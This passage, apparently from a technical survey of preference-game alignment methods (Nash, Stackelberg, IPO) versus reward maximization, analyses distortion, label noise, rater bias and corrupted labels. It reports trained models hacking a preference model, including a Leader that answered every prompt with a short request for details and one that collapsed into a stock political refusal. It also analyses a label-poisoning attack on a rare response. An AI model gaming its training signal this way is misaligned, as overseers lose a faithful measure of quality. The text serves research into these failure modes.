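The proof uses the fact that the game's solution wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. It then bounds the logistic curve with straight lines, using its slope at zero, L = 1/4, and the slope of the chord from 0 to β, ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For any x and y, the average win rate of x over y exceeds one half by at most β(L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)), where U is average utility. When x is the game's solution and y is the best policy, x wins at least half the time, so this bound must be at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the solution's, and L/ℓ is the formula above.

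No method can do better if each user supplies only one comparison. In the worst case, a small minority has utility 1 for one response and 0 for the rest, while the majority slightly favours every other response over that one. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50–50, so no method can tell from the comparisons which response has the highest average utility.

Without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion of reward maximization is at least roughly β when β is large, and at most the square of the game's value.

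| β | Chance that a user picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 | Distortion of the game | Upper bound for reward maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL limit, the game keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of reward maximization can grow exponentially in β. In an example that Gölz and colleagues construct, almost all comparisons involve a popular response c, which the reference policy almost never gives. The KL limit prevents the policy from switching to c, so it has to choose between a and b. The reward model was fitted mainly to how a and b compare with c, and it ranks b higher even though a gives users far more utility on average. If pairs are sampled in a correlated way, the distortion can be unbounded.

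This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of the preference game, but it rests on several assumptions. In the exponential example, the compared responses must come from a very different distribution than the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two distributions match, as they roughly do when developers collect comparisons of the reference model's own responses. They also consider a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and assume that raters have some chance of comparing any given pair. They do not address generalization from one prompt to another. Their error term for finite data grows as the rarest response becomes rarer, so the guarantee is weakest for the unfamiliar responses that cause overoptimization.

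Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the bound also covers only the population average. They took ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person, and measured distortion within six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. For the worst-off group, the preference game's distortion averaged 1.28, against 1.12 for a policy that picked coffees uniformly at random. The game had raised average welfare at the expense of several groups. In a second study, with synthetic ratings of six answers to a science question, the game had lower distortion than the uniform policy (1.36 against 1.74), partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. Neither study included a reward maximizer. In both, a method that varied its answers by group had the lowest distortion,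 at 1.08 and 1.07.

### Objections to the target

When no response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner has to randomize. Pásztor and colleagues object to this where consistency and reliability matter, since two people with the same question may get different answers. Swamy and colleagues see randomness as a benefit, because a policy that always sides with one half of a divided population leaves the other half dissatisfied. But randomizing doesn't match answers to people, as an example from Brodkey and colleagues shows. Two equally large groups choose between two responses, and each group values only the response that the other doesn't. Any policy that ignores who is asking satisfies half the users on average, whether it randomizes or always gives the same answer. Giving each group its preferred response would satisfy everyone.

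Under the three-cycle rule, a response's probability depends on the comparison between the other two responses, so it can rise when the response itself becomes less popular. Pásztor and colleagues describe three groups of raters, who rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Suppose the first group grows from a third of the raters to 40% while the others shrink to 30% each.

| | Equal groups | 40%, 30%, 30% |
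|---|---|---|
| C's win rate against A | 66.7% | 60% |
| C's win rate against B | 33.3% | 30% |
| A's win rate against B | 66.7% | 70% |
| C's probability in the von Neumann winner | 33.3% | 40% |

C's probability goes up even though C now does worse against both A and B, and the group that has grown ranks it last. C is the only response that beats A, and it now does so by a smaller margin, so the policy must give C more often to stop a rival from winning more than half the time by always giving A. The solution's probabilities are chosen so that no rival can win more than half the time, and they don't measure how much raters like each response. This weakens the argument that the equilibrium represents a diverse population, at least when preferences are cyclic.

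### Stackelberg learning as a rival

Pásztor and colleagues propose to avoid the randomness by having the players move in turn. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, a Leader writes a response, and a Follower sees it and writes one that raters should prefer. The Leader's best choice is the response with the highest win rate against its strongest reply. In the 40-30-30 example, A wins 40% of the time against its strongest reply, while B and C win only 30% against theirs, so the Leader always gives A. The Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B.

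This makes the policy decisive again, but it brings back weaknesses that the von Neumann winner avoids. A policy that always gives A loses to C 60% of the time. The Leader's choice also jumps from A to B as soon as the second group becomes larger than the first, much as the reward maximizer's did.

The Follower is useful when a user can ask for another answer. With three equal groups, two draws from the von Neumann winner include the user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. The Leader's response and one Follower revision include it 67% of the time. Adding a second revision always includes it, because the three responses complete the cycle.

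The team tested the method by training Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes on preferences derived from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings on five attributes, including helpfulness and verbosity. They compared the method with Nash-MD-PG, a practical version of Nash-MD, and RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that maximizes average reward.

| Win rate against the policy trained with Nash-MD-PG | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
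|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 39.3% | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| Stackelberg Leader | 50.3% | 37.7% | 36.2% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 59.4% | 51.1% | 49.3% |

The Follower's advantage at the smallest size disappears in the larger models, even though the Follower gets to revise an existing answer. A more serious problem is that the same preference model supplied the training signal and judged these comparisons, so high scores could reflect overoptimization. In one apparent case, under one setting of the training weights, the 1.5-billion-parameter Leader beat its starting model 85% of the time according to the preference model, while answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. The smallest RLOO model also collapsed into a stock refusal to discuss politics. Training through a game on a general preference model evidently did not prevent this kind of failure.

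A larger experiment used separate models for training and evaluation. Stackelberg training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the Leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the Follower fell to 61.9%. The team did not train a Nash policy at this scale, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from moving in turn and how much from playing a game at all.

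### How common are cycles?

How much this matters in practice depends on how often real preferences are cyclic. Pásztor and colleagues examined 20 responses to each validation prompt in HelpSteer2 and found at least one cycle on 57% of the prompts. A single cycle of any length was enough to count, and 20 responses contain 1,140 possible trios, so this share can be high even when cycles are rare. About three-quarters of the prompts had fewer than ten cycles, including the 43% that had none.

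The votes behind these cycles came from five reward models, not directly from people. The researchers trained one model for each attribute and had all five vote on every pair of answers, with shorter and simpler ones counting as better. The attributes conflict, which makes cycles more likely, and the models agreed with held-out ratings only 59% to 78% of the time, so some cycles may come from model error. Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier studies that found intransitive choices among people and among language models acting as judges, but they give no rate for either. Munos and colleagues say that whether individuals have non-transitive preferences is a long-standing research question, and base their argument on the point that a population can have them even if no individual does. The 57% figure shows that combining several criteria by majority vote can produce cycles on realistic prompts,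 but it doesn't show how often majority votes among human raters would produce them.

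## Does it withstand noisy or biased labels better?

The examples so far assumed that raters' choices were accurate, but real labels contain errors. Swamy and colleagues count robustness to noise among the main benefits of dropping the reward model. Whether they are right depends on the kind of error, because random mistakes distort the preference probabilities differently from a bias that raters share.

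### Random flips

Suppose every label has the same probability e, below one half, of coming out reversed. If raters truly prefer y to y′ with probability P*(y ≻ y′), the recorded labels favour y with probability

P_e(y ≻ y′) = (1 − e) · P*(y ≻ y′) + e · (1 − P*(y ≻ y′)) = e + (1 − 2e) · P*(y ≻ y′).

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a 90% preference looks like a 74% preference. A flip rate e below 50% multiplies the winning margin between two responses by 1 − 2e. The margins between policies are averages of these margins, so they shrink by the same factor and keep their signs. Flips therefore leave the von Neumann winner unchanged, even if the preferences contain a cycle.

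Label flips don't change which response maximizes the fitted reward either. When one policy generates both responses in every comparison, the fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate, as derived earlier. Flips turn each average win rate w into e + (1 − 2e)w, which keeps the order. If a true reward exists, the response with the highest true reward also has the highest average win rate, so it still ranks first.

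This argument can fail if developers choose the pairs selectively. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 6, 5, 4 and 0, and nearly all the comparisons are of A with D, C with D, or B with C. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B, C and D rewards of about 2.2, 2.8, 2.0 and 0, so B ranks above A. This happens because A and C both almost always beat D, and after the flips their records against D look nearly the same. B's wins over C are then enough to put it above A. A preference model trained on enough direct comparisons of A and B would still predict that A wins 68% of them. The game therefore has an advantage here, but only if the few comparisons of A with B are enough for a reliable estimate.

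Both methods also need more data when labels are noisy. To detect a margin that has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2e with the same confidence, developers need 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. If they know e, they can correct the shrinkage. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for labels that a privacy mechanism flips on purpose. It codes each label as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2e), which makes the average equal to the true margin. The sampling-error term in the paper's bounds then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e) for both the reward objective and the game.

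How a method averages its labels matters when data is limited. In Swamy and colleagues' label-flipping experiment, self-play matched the reward-model baseline in some of the control tasks and did noticeably worse in others.

Swamy and colleagues had expected self-play to be less robust, because a reward model fitted to many labels averages out their errors. Self-play instead used the raw labels from comparing each attempt with a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100. If the queue holds ten attempts and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, an attempt that is better than all the others wins 80% of its comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. They suggest that a preference model, fitted repeatedly during training, might close the gap. Their result therefore contradicts the idea that removing the reward model makes training more robust to noise,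 but doesn't count against the minimax objective itself.

### Near-ties

Swamy and colleagues' argument about a divided population also involves noise. Sampling error may give one of two equally popular options a slightly higher reward, and a reward maximizer will then choose that option almost every time. Such errors are common, since if two evenly matched options are compared 100 times, one of them will win at least 55 comparisons about 37% of the time.

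However, the unregularized game has the same problem. If the estimated probability that A beats B is 0.55 instead of 0.50, always giving A beats any policy that sometimes gives B, so the von Neumann winner always gives A. The equilibrium shifted gradually in the earlier examples because they contained a preference cycle, which requires at least three options.

The objectives do differ once there is a KL penalty. In the regularized game, the equilibrium policy is the best reply to itself, which means that

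π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(P̂(y ≻ π)/τ).

If A is preferred to B 55% of the time and these are the only two options, A's win rate against the policy is 0.05 higher than B's, however often the policy gives each. With τ = 0.05 and a reference policy that gives both equally often, the log-odds of A in the preference game are 0.05/0.05 = 1, so its probability is σ(1) = 0.731. Under reward maximization, A's reward is log(0.55/0.45) = 0.201 higher than B's. Dividing by the same τ gives log-odds of about 4 and a probability of 0.982.

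| Objective | KL weight τ | Payoff of A minus payoff of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference game | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.731 |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.731 |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 0.05 | 0.201 | 0.982 |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.732 |

Under the true preference of 0.50, all four policies would give each option half the time, so the game reduces the error without removing it. Its advantage at equal τ comes from the scale of the payoffs. Near one half, log-odds change about four times as fast as probabilities, so a reward maximizer with four times the KL weight reaches almost the same policy as the game.

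### Bounded payoffs without a game

The second row of the table is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive from a broader family of objectives:

maximize over π: E[Ψ(P*(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from a fixed policy μ.

Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ converts the probability into log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution is the same as for reward maximization and DPO. IPO uses the probability unchanged, so it maximizes the win rate against μ.

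Log-odds have no upper limit, so if y beats y′ in every recorded comparison, the best-fitting difference in reward is infinite and the optimal policy never gives y′, however large τ is. Azar and colleagues point out that this happens easily in small samples. When raters prefer y 80% of the time, there is a 0.51 probability that three comparisons will all favour it. With τ = 1 and an even reference policy, those three labels would raise y's probability from the correct 0.80 to 1 under reward maximization, but only from 0.574 to 0.622 under IPO.

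The game also has this protection, and would have it even with a fixed opponent. Munos and colleagues say their objective differs from most earlier ones in two ways: it uses the preference probabilities directly, without a non-linear transformation, and it has no fixed opponent. The first difference is enough to produce the results in the table. IPO shares it but keeps a fixed opponent, so it lacks the game's worst-case guarantee, and its solution depends on μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO because the formula for its solution separates the effect of μ from that of the reference policy.

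Unlimited log-odds cause less trouble for ordinary reward modelling than for DPO. Azar and colleagues observe that a fitted reward model usually underfits unanimous labels, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes the same point. If a preference game does better than DPO on noisy labels, a well-regularized reward model might therefore have outperformed DPO too.

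Bounded payoffs also protect less when τ is small. Since two win rates can differ by as much as one, training can multiply the ratio of two responses' probabilities by up to e^(1/τ), which is about 485 million at τ = 0.05. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove that IPO can fail even when no comparisons are mislabeled. In their example, the data cover the best of three responses well but contain very few comparisons of a poor one. If the poor response's true reward is one lower than that of the response it is compared with, it still has a 27% chance of winning, and a single lucky win can be enough to mislead training.

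IPO then has at least about a 10% chance of learning a policy whose expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is more than 0.15 below the best available. DPO fails in the same way. So does χPO, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy, when that penalty has a small enough weight. A good but rarely compared response can also lose by chance, and training then makes a good initial model worse. Rashidinejad and Tian allow the comparisons to come from a different model than the one being trained. They don't analyse the preference game, but IPO's failure shows that bounded payoffs alone aren't enough to prevent this kind of failure.

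### Biased raters

Random flips can't reverse a preference until they affect half the labels, but a bias shared by far fewer raters can. Suppose careful raters prefer a concise answer A to a padded answer B 60% of the time, while a share b of raters always picks the longer one. A then wins 0.6 · (1 − b) of the comparisons, so B wins the majority once b exceeds one-sixth. Collecting more labels from the same raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The same calculation applies to raters who always pick the more flattering answer.

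Since P* describes what raters choose, the bias is now part of P*, and P* no longer reflects what the developers want. The von Neumann winner and the reward maximizer both always give B. This isn't overoptimization as defined earlier, because P̂ may match P* exactly. The worst-case opponent can't correct the bias, because the same raters judge its responses. If they favour the longer answer at every length, any response loses to a longer one, and only the longest response the policy can write remains unbeaten.

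The game does have an advantage when a bias changes the size of some majorities without reversing any. In the earlier example where A beat both B and C 55% of the time, B got the highest reward from evenly sampled data because it beat C 90% of the time. Suppose careful raters would prefer B to C only 55% of the time, and a length bias affecting only this pair raises that to 90%. The bias then changes the reward maximizer from A to B, but the von Neumann winner is A with or without it.

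### Twenty labels in ten thousand

An attacker can do more damage by concentrating on one response. Suppose the reference policy wrote both responses in each of 10,000 comparisons and produces response D 0.1% of the time, so D appears in about 20 comparisons. Raters would prefer D only 10% of the time, and all other responses are equally good, but the attacker labels D the winner in all 20. The attacker controls 0.2% of the labels, but these are the only evidence about D.

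Without a KL penalty, both objectives now lead to a policy that always gives D. This policy loses 90% of comparisons judged by real raters and has a duality gap of 0.8. To calculate the effect of a penalty, we add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to D's record, which keeps its reward finite. Its estimated win probability is then 21/22, or 0.955, and its reward is log 21 = 3.04 above the others'. We assume the preference model applies this estimate to all of D's rivals, as the reward model does automatically.

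| KL weight τ | Probability of D in the game | Probability of D under reward maximization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 8.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

At the two larger weights, the game resists the attack well, again because its payoffs are bounded. IPO would give the same probabilities, and a reward maximizer with τ = 0.67 would also give D 8.6% of the time. But the same bound would also limit how often the policy gives a rare response whose 20 wins were genuine, and the labels alone don't show whether the wins are genuine.

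### What corruption-robust methods add

Researchers who prove guarantees against corrupted labels change how the learner uses those labels. For an online learner that receives comparisons, *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) bounds the total loss by the sum of two terms, one for poor decisions under uncertainty and one for errors in the feedback. Solving the preference game more accurately would not correct those errors, so the learner has to use the labels differently.

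Zhou and colleagues compare the two objectives most directly, because they analyse both under the same model of corruption, in which each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary wrong distribution. They replace the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. This gives a wrong label less influence, because the squared loss can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic loss is 9.2 when a model is 99.99% confident and the label disagrees.

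With this loss, the bound for the reward objective contains a term proportional to √α, and so does the bound on the duality gap under general preferences, apart from a logarithmic factor. More data doesn't shrink this term. At α = 1%, √α is 0.1, though Zhou and colleagues believe a sharper proof could replace √α with α. The reward bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The game's bound lacks this factor but depends more heavily on coverage. The game's algorithm applies the robust step when fitting the preference model, then uses the same self-play as an earlier algorithm for uncorrupted data.

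Their model of corruption doesn't cover the attack on D, because it gives every label the same chance of being corrupted. At α = 0.2%, D's apparent win rate could rise only from 10% to 10.2%. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a stronger attacker, who inspects the dataset and changes any fraction ε of it, including the responses. They fit the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the fraction ε of comparisons that fit worst. They then build a confidence set around the estimate and choose a policy pessimistically, using a reinforcement-learning method that also tolerates corruption.

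In their bounds, the loss from corruption is nearly proportional to ε when the data cover every direction that matters for the reward, and to √ε or the fourth root of ε under weaker coverage conditions. At ε = 0.2%, these quantities are 0.002, 0.045 and 0.21, before multiplying by constants that can be large.

Trimming relies on honest labels to contradict the false ones. In the example, D's 20 labels all agree, so if the reward model can score D separately from other responses, it fits them perfectly and trimming keeps them. The bound in the full-coverage theorem reflects this by dividing ε by a measure of how well the data cover the least-covered direction. Both are about 0.2% here, so the bound guarantees nothing.

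Seeking an equilibrium doesn't remove the need for these steps. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies several agents, each with its own reward, and looks for a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating. The game differs from the one between responses, but the paper's algorithm also starts with trimmed likelihood and adds pessimism. Explicit robustness can also help without a game. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) trained language models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on ranked lists, after swapping near-tied responses or corrupting the top rank. A robust loss barely reduced performance with clean labels and clearly improved it with corrupted ones, most of all when the top rank was severely corrupted.

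When the learner can request new comparisons, an attacker has to keep corrupting labels to maintain the deception. Theorists study this in dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an attacker see each pair and its true label before deciding whether to flip it, up to C times in T rounds. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which the earlier data say little, so the first few labels for a response like D would have limited influence. If the reward is a linear function of d known features, the total regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best option) is at most of order

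(d√T + dC)/κ,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into win probabilities. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in general.

For the logistic curve, κ becomes tiny when rewards can differ widely, because the curve is nearly flat where one response almost always wins. Di and colleagues' refined algorithm removes κ from the √T term but not from the corruption term. An attacker who sees the pairs can concentrate label flips on one-sided comparisons, where a wrong label distorts the reward estimate most.

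These results all concern rewards. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) is closer to the preference game because it assumes only that one option, the von Neumann winner, beats every other. Average regret goes to zero if total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds. According to Di and colleagues' summary, corruption adds to the regret in proportion to its amount.

In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, by contrast, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) let an adversary choose new preferences in every round but measure success by those same preferences. They compare the learner with the option that has the highest average win rate, and prove that regret of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is achievable for K options over T rounds and is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee covers preferences that change unpredictably, but not labels that misreport stable preferences.

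Most of these guarantees require some limit on the corruption. Di and colleagues' algorithm must be given the number of flipped labels, or a guess at it, in advance. If the true number exceeds the guess, the bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, and so guarantees nothing. They cite a proof that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable against an attacker who sees the learner's choices. Against such an attacker, an algorithm that is nearly optimal on clean labels can't also keep average regret falling towards zero once the number of corrupted labels reaches the order of √T, about 100 in 10,000 rounds.

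## Does the opponent in the game guard against errors in the learned preference model?

Training a policy against the worst possible opponent doesn't test it against errors in the learned preference model P̂, because the minimum in the game's objective is over rival policies, while P̂ stays fixed. We can picture P̂ as a table with a win probability for every pair of responses. Changing the opponent changes which columns of the table count, but it doesn't change any entry.

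The worst-case opponent for π can always be a single response, because a mixture of responses can't do better against π than its best member. That opponent is the response with the highest average win rate against π according to P̂. If P̂ wrongly predicts that a bad response beats every other response, then no opponent beats it under P̂, and the game doesn't correct the error.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, warn that policies can exploit spuriously high scores outside the data under a preference model as well as under a reward model. Like Ahmed and colleagues, they respond by adding a second minimum to the ordinary game, taken over plausible preference functions.

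### What self-play guarantees

Some of the confusion comes from the word "adversarial", which has a specific meaning in the theory of self-play. The main theorem of Swamy and colleagues relies on no-regret algorithms. In each of T rounds, such an algorithm picks a policy and then learns how every available policy would have scored. Its regret, Reg(T), is the total score of the best single policy in hindsight minus its own total. Average regret, Reg(T)/T, must go to zero as T grows for any sequence of scoring rules, even one an adversary designs to make the algorithm fail.

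In self-play, a policy's score in round t is its winning margin against p_t, the algorithm's own current policy. The margin of p_t against itself is zero, so the algorithm's total is zero too. Its regret is then the total margin by which the best fixed rival q would have beaten the whole sequence:

max over q of [margin(q, p_1) + … + margin(q, p_T)] ≤ Reg(T).

Dividing the sum by T gives q's margin against p̄, the average of the T policies. No rival can beat p̄ by more than Reg(T)/T, so the duality gap of p̄ is at most Reg(T)/T. Swamy and colleagues state the bound as 2Reg(T)/T because they measure payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles the gap. In their proof, two copies of the algorithm play each other. Since the game is symmetric, copies that start out identical stay identical, so one is enough.

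Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, raises the probability of each response exponentially with its past scores. With 1,000 possible responses, Hedge's textbook regret bound limits Reg(T)/T to about 0.037 after 10,000 rounds, so no rival would win more than 51.9% of comparisons with p̄.

The adversary in this theory controls which opponents the learner meets, whereas the attackers in research on corrupted labels change the recorded preferences themselves. In self-play, the opponents are the learner's own successive policies. The preference function is the same in every round, so if developers use P̂ as that function, p̄ approaches the von Neumann winner of P̂, errors included. Swamy and colleagues list uncertainty in learned preference functions as a direction for future research.

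### From the learned game to the true one

A short calculation shows how much of the guarantee survives when P̂ is wrong. Let π̂ be a von Neumann winner under P̂, so that P̂(π̂ ≻ π) is at least 1/2 for every policy π. The true win rate differs from the estimated one by the average error on the pairs that the two policies produce. With y drawn from π̂ and y′ from π,

P*(π̂ ≻ π) = P̂(π̂ ≻ π) − E[P̂(y ≻ y′) − P*(y ≻ y′)]

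≥ 1/2 − E|P̂(y ≻ y′) − P*(y ≻ y′)|.

If training stops while the duality gap under P̂ is still g, the right side falls by a further g/2. In the Hedge example, g/2 is at most 0.019. More rounds would shrink it but would not reduce the term for error in P̂. If P̂ is off by 0.2 on average on the relevant pairs, the guaranteed win rate stays below 30% however long training continues.

The reward objective has a similar bound. Let π̂ now maximize the average learned reward r̂, and let r* be the true reward. Since no π has a higher average r̂ than π̂,

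E_π[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

The policy can fall short of π in true reward only to the extent that r̂ is too low for π's responses or too high for the policy's own. If r̂ is within ε of the true reward for every response, the shortfall is at most 2ε.

When the Bradley-Terry model holds, we can compare the two bounds as win rates. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so a response whose true reward is within 2ε of the best wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of its comparisons with any rival. If developers instead turn the same scores into a preference model and play the game on it, each win probability is off by at most ε/2. The game's bound is therefore also 1/2 − ε/2, so the worst-case opponent adds no protection.

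Both bounds become useful if the error is small everywhere. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) contains a theorem that relies on this condition in a different setting, where several agents act together and a separate reward model represents the preferences about each. If the learned rewards are uniformly close to the true ones, up to a change of scale, an equilibrium under the learned rewards is an approximate equilibrium under the true ones. In the theorem, the uniform error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. That step is doubtful for a language model, because more comparisons of ordinary answers needn't reduce the error on strange ones.

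Liu and colleagues make the same point about reward models, which can predict well on the training distribution but badly on the distribution that the optimized policy produces. Suppose a preference model is perfect except on comparisons with one response, where it is off by 0.8, and the reference policy gives that response once in 10,000 answers. On fresh pairs from the reference policy, the average error is 0.00016. If a policy always gives that response, the average error is 0.8 when its answers are compared with any other response.

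Formenti and colleagues bound the estimation error in a toy case where raters compare each pair among K responses n times. They assume that each response has a true reward and that its probability of beating another is one half plus the difference in their rewards. One estimator treats every pair separately, while the other pools all of a response's comparisons to estimate its reward. The upper bound on the largest error is greater for the separate estimates by a factor of order √K. With 100 responses and 100 comparisons of each pair, the largest error is, with 95% confidence, at most about 25 percentage points for separate estimates and 4 for rewards.

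They present this as a reason preference models may be easier to hack than reward models. But the argument compares upper bounds on error, not actual errors, and a neural preference model also pools information across pairs.

### Two kinds of error

The transfer bound treats all errors alike, but the game handles some better than others. Suppose y1 beats both y2 and y3, and y2 beats y3, each with a true probability of 0.9. The best policy then always outputs y1. One flawed preference model consistently overrates y3, predicting that it beats both y1 and y2 90% of the time. Another is wrong only about y3 against y1.

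| | True preferences | y3 overrated against both | y3 overrated against y1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 beats y2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| y1 beats y3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| y2 beats y3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Von Neumann winner | always y1 | always y3 | one third each |
| Its true win rate against y1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.233 |
| Its true duality gap | 0 | 0.8 | 0.533 |

With the consistent error, both the game and a reward model fitted to the same preferences favour y3, the worst of the three responses, as they did with response D earlier. The opponent could expose the mistake by giving y1, but under P̂ y1 loses to y3 nine times in ten, so the opponent's best reply is also y3. Self-play moves toward y3 from the start because, against an even mixture of the three responses, y3 appears to win 77% of the time, compared with 50% for y1 and 23% for y2.

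With the inconsistent error, P̂ contains a false cycle, so the three-cycle rule gives each response a third of the probability. The comparison of y2 with y3, which P̂ gets right, keeps the policy from moving entirely to y3. The policy's true win rate against y1 is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.233. This equals the transfer bound, since P̂ is off by 0.8 on a third of the pairs. The game limits the damage, but the policy still loses more than three-quarters of its comparisons with y1.

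A reward model also dilutes this error by averaging, but the outcome depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose bad labels on comparisons of y1 with y3 cause the wrong preference, and the two other pairs are equally common.

| Share of comparisons between y1 and y3 | Response with the highest reward | Reward maximizer's true win rate against y1 | Game's true win rate against y1 |
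|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | y1 | 0.5 | 0.233 |
| One third | all three tie | between 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.233 |
| 50% | y3 | 0.1 | 0.233 |

When the bad comparisons are rare, evidence from the other pairs outweighs them and the reward model finds the right answer. When they are common, it picks y3. The game's result doesn't depend on the frequencies, so it does equally well in all three cases, avoiding the worst outcome but missing the best one. If nobody had compared y1 with y3, the reward model would still pick y1, while the game's policy would depend on the preference model's prediction for that pair, as in the earlier example of a missing pair.

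The game protects better against an error in P̂ when another response is nearly as good as the best one. Suppose y1 truly beats y2 55% of the time, and P̂ is again wrong only about y3 against y1. By the three-cycle rule, y3's probability is proportional to the small margin between y1 and y2, so the policy gives y3 only 6% of the time and y1 and y2 47% each. Its true win rate against y1 is 45%. The advantage over reward maximization is still tiny, because maximizing a reward model fitted to pairs that appear equally often would produce y2, which also beats y1 45% of the time.

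### Which errors will training find?

Training searches the enormous number of responses a language model can produce for those with the highest payoff, so finding a consistent error is less a matter of chance than it is with three responses. In self-play, the payoff is an average over the current policy's responses, and this favours responses that the learned preference model P̂ overrates against most of them.

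For example, suppose a million candidate responses are all equally good, so every true preference is 50–50. Let the error in P̂ on each pair be the sum of two normally distributed parts. The first is the same for a candidate against every rival and has a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is specific to the pair, independent of everything else, and has a standard deviation of 0.20. The pair-specific part is four times as large on a single comparison, but averaging over 100 different rivals reduces its standard deviation to 0.02. The candidate that looks best would then appear to win about 76% of the time, and roughly 23 of the 26 extra percentage points would come from the error that applies to every rival.

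Against a single fixed response, by contrast, about 94% of an apparent advantage would be pair-specific. A varied set of opponents therefore offers some protection, because it stops the policy from exploiting errors specific to one comparison. But the game can't protect against errors that are consistent across opponents. The calculation is only an illustration. As the policy concentrates on fewer responses, it averages over fewer opponents, and pair-specific errors matter more again.

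The design of preference models gives some reason to expect consistent errors. The models in Formenti and colleagues' experiments turn each response into a list of 16 numbers, then compare two responses' lists with a rule that allows cyclic preferences. If unusual wording distorts a response's numbers, the distortion enters every comparison involving that response and has a similar effect against rivals with similar numbers. A model that reads both responses together may make more errors specific to a pair.

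Gupta and colleagues found a hint of consistent errors when they trained helpful assistants with Nash-EMA, a version of Munos and colleagues' method in which the opponent is a running average of past policies. Nash-EMA's best win rate over the reference policy was close to that of Gupta and colleagues' own pessimistic method, but its answers were on average much longer and more idiosyncratic. A preference model that overrates length will overrate a long answer against any shorter one. However, the evaluator was also a language model, so the result doesn't show whether people would have liked the long answers less.

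### Searching for disagreement

Formenti and colleagues' search for ensemble disagreement, described earlier, shows how well optimization finds a preference model's errors. They used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a synthetic oracle to relabel 89,625 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and answers. They then trained five preference models, each built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 10,000 comparisons each, with no prompts shared between models. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the models' average prediction agreed with the oracle 75.7% of the time.

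The ensemble's five predictions varied more on comparisons it was likely to get wrong. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth of held-out comparisons with the lowest variance, and on 59.4% of the tenth with the highest. Variance is only moderately good at detecting individual mistakes, since a randomly chosen error has a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time.

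The researchers then trained two more 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,000 prompts, a Leader to keep disagreement low and a Follower to raise it with its reply. To evaluate the models on new prompts, they set a threshold that only 10% of the untrained models' comparisons exceeded. They then asked the oracle up to 11 times about each of 1,600 comparisons from the trained pair and 1,600 from the untrained pair. A comparison counts as wrong here if the ensemble's average prediction reversed the oracle's preference.

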